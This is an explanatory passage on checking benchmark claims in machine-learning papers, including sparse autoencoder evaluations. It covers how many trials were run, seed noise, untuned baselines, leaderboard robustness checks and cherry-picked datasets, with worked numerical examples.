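A candidate with a higher overall score can still be worse if it damages an important part of the task, and *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes such cases. Here, a candidate that gains 0.020 on four fifths of the concepts and loses 0.035 on the rest also has an average gain of 0.009, and whether it is an improvement depends on which concepts got worse.

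### Questions to ask about a published claim

Someone reading a paper usually can't retrain the finalists and may not have the log. It helps to ask these questions in order:

1. Did the authors measure the gain on seeds and data that played no part in choosing the winner? If so, the number of trials matters much less.
2. How large is the lead compared with the variation between training runs?
3. How many designs, settings, seeds, checkpoints and metrics could the authors have chosen from?
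4. Did the baseline get as much tuning and computing time as the new method?
5. Do random and deliberately broken SAEs score clearly worse on the metric?
6. Does the gain appear on most tasks, and on another language model?

A result from only one training seed is a warning sign. In Chanin's test of four similar SAE variants, the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.67 on sae-probes at k = 5 but −0.20 on SCR at N = 10. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) includes several independent seeds, strong baselines and 95% confidence intervals in its minimum standard.

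A lead smaller than the noise is also weak evidence, even if the researchers tried only one candidate. If the paper doesn't report the noise, a reader can use an estimate from an audit such as Chanin's, though those figures mostly leave out training-seed noise.

An untuned baseline can distort a comparison more than selection does. Zhang and Zhao's program appeared to beat two established systems, winning 57.1% of 513 datasets with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁴. But it had chosen its models by their test scores and used a median of 120 seconds per dataset under a 60-second limit, while one competitor used 62. Zhang and Zhao reran part of the comparison with a separate validation set, an enforced time limit and equal computing resources. The program's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about the one-third expected if all three systems were equally good. Selecting on the test set explained 4.8 points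 of the drop, and unequal computing time explained most of the rest.

For the last question, Oh (2026), in *Position*, suggests three checks that need only the published table of results:

- The average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- The method wins on more than 60% of tasks.
- Reversing the ranking would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

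On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one check. But passing every check is weak evidence when there are few tasks. A lead of 0.2 standard deviations is about two standard errors over 113 datasets, but less than half a standard error over five datasets.

### When the number of trials is unknown

Many papers don't say how many trials were run. Nikolopoulos points out that the number is often implicit or hidden when each trial depends on earlier ones. A reader can first look for a reproducibility checklist at the end of the paper. The checklist in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) covers the number and range of settings tried before the final experiments, and the one in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) also covers how the authors chose the final setting.

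If a paper lists the values considered for each setting, readers can find the size of the grid by multiplying together the number of values for each setting. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) lists them for a trading method. Its results table has eight rows, but its grid has 2,916 combinations of settings, or 14,580 runs with five seeds each. The paper uses 14,580 to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance that *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014) introduced to correct for the number of trials. For independent trials, luck adds about 1.4 standard deviations to the best of eight results and about 4 to the best of 14,580. The paper notes that 14,580 is the number of possible runs, not the number completed, so the correction may be too large.

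Without a grid, the reader can work backwards from the lead and ask how many worthless trials would be enough to produce it.

| Lead, in standard deviations of the noise | Most trials for which the chance of such a lead stays below 5% | Trials for which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 37 | 500 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 180,000 | 2.4 million |

At 20 minutes per run, one graphics processor can complete 37 trials overnight but needs about three weeks for 1,600. A lead of three standard deviations is therefore easy to get by luck, but a lead of five is very hard to get that way. The table assumes an accurately measured baseline. If the researchers ran the baseline only once, the reader should divide the lead by 1.4 before using the table.

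A quicker method is to subtract four standard deviations from the lead, which is about what luck alone would give the best of more than 10,000 trials on average. The exact number of trials matters little, because ten times as many add only 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations at this scale. In the invented case, four standard deviations are 0.040, which is more than the whole lead of 0.031. This method is cautious, since subtracting the expected luck made estimates too low in Pav's simulations when the true values were normally distributed.

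Neither method accounts for authors choosing which datasets to report. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) warn in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* that the choice of datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing results and the averaging method can all affect a comparison.

A long list of datasets can make a false claim easier to support, as Komiyama and Maehara (2018) showed in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and a paper reports only the 20 of 40 datasets where it compares best. Its average lead on those 20 will be about 0.8 standard deviations of the lead across datasets, but a significance test requires only 0.37. On real data, Komiyama and Maehara made logistic regression appear to beat a stronger method by choosing among 66 datasets.

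They propose that an outside inspector run the method on additional datasets and compare the two averages. The inspector doesn't need to know how many datasets the authors tried. Suppose a paper reports an average lead of 0.012 on 20 datasets, and an inspector finds 0.001 on 30 others. If leads vary across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference is

(0.012 − 0.001) / (0.02 × √(1/20 + 1/30)) = 1.9 standard errors

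That is a reason to suspect selective reporting. The inspector's 0.001 is also the better estimate of the gain, if the 30 datasets are a fair sample. If the SAEs are public, the inspector can run this check without training anything.
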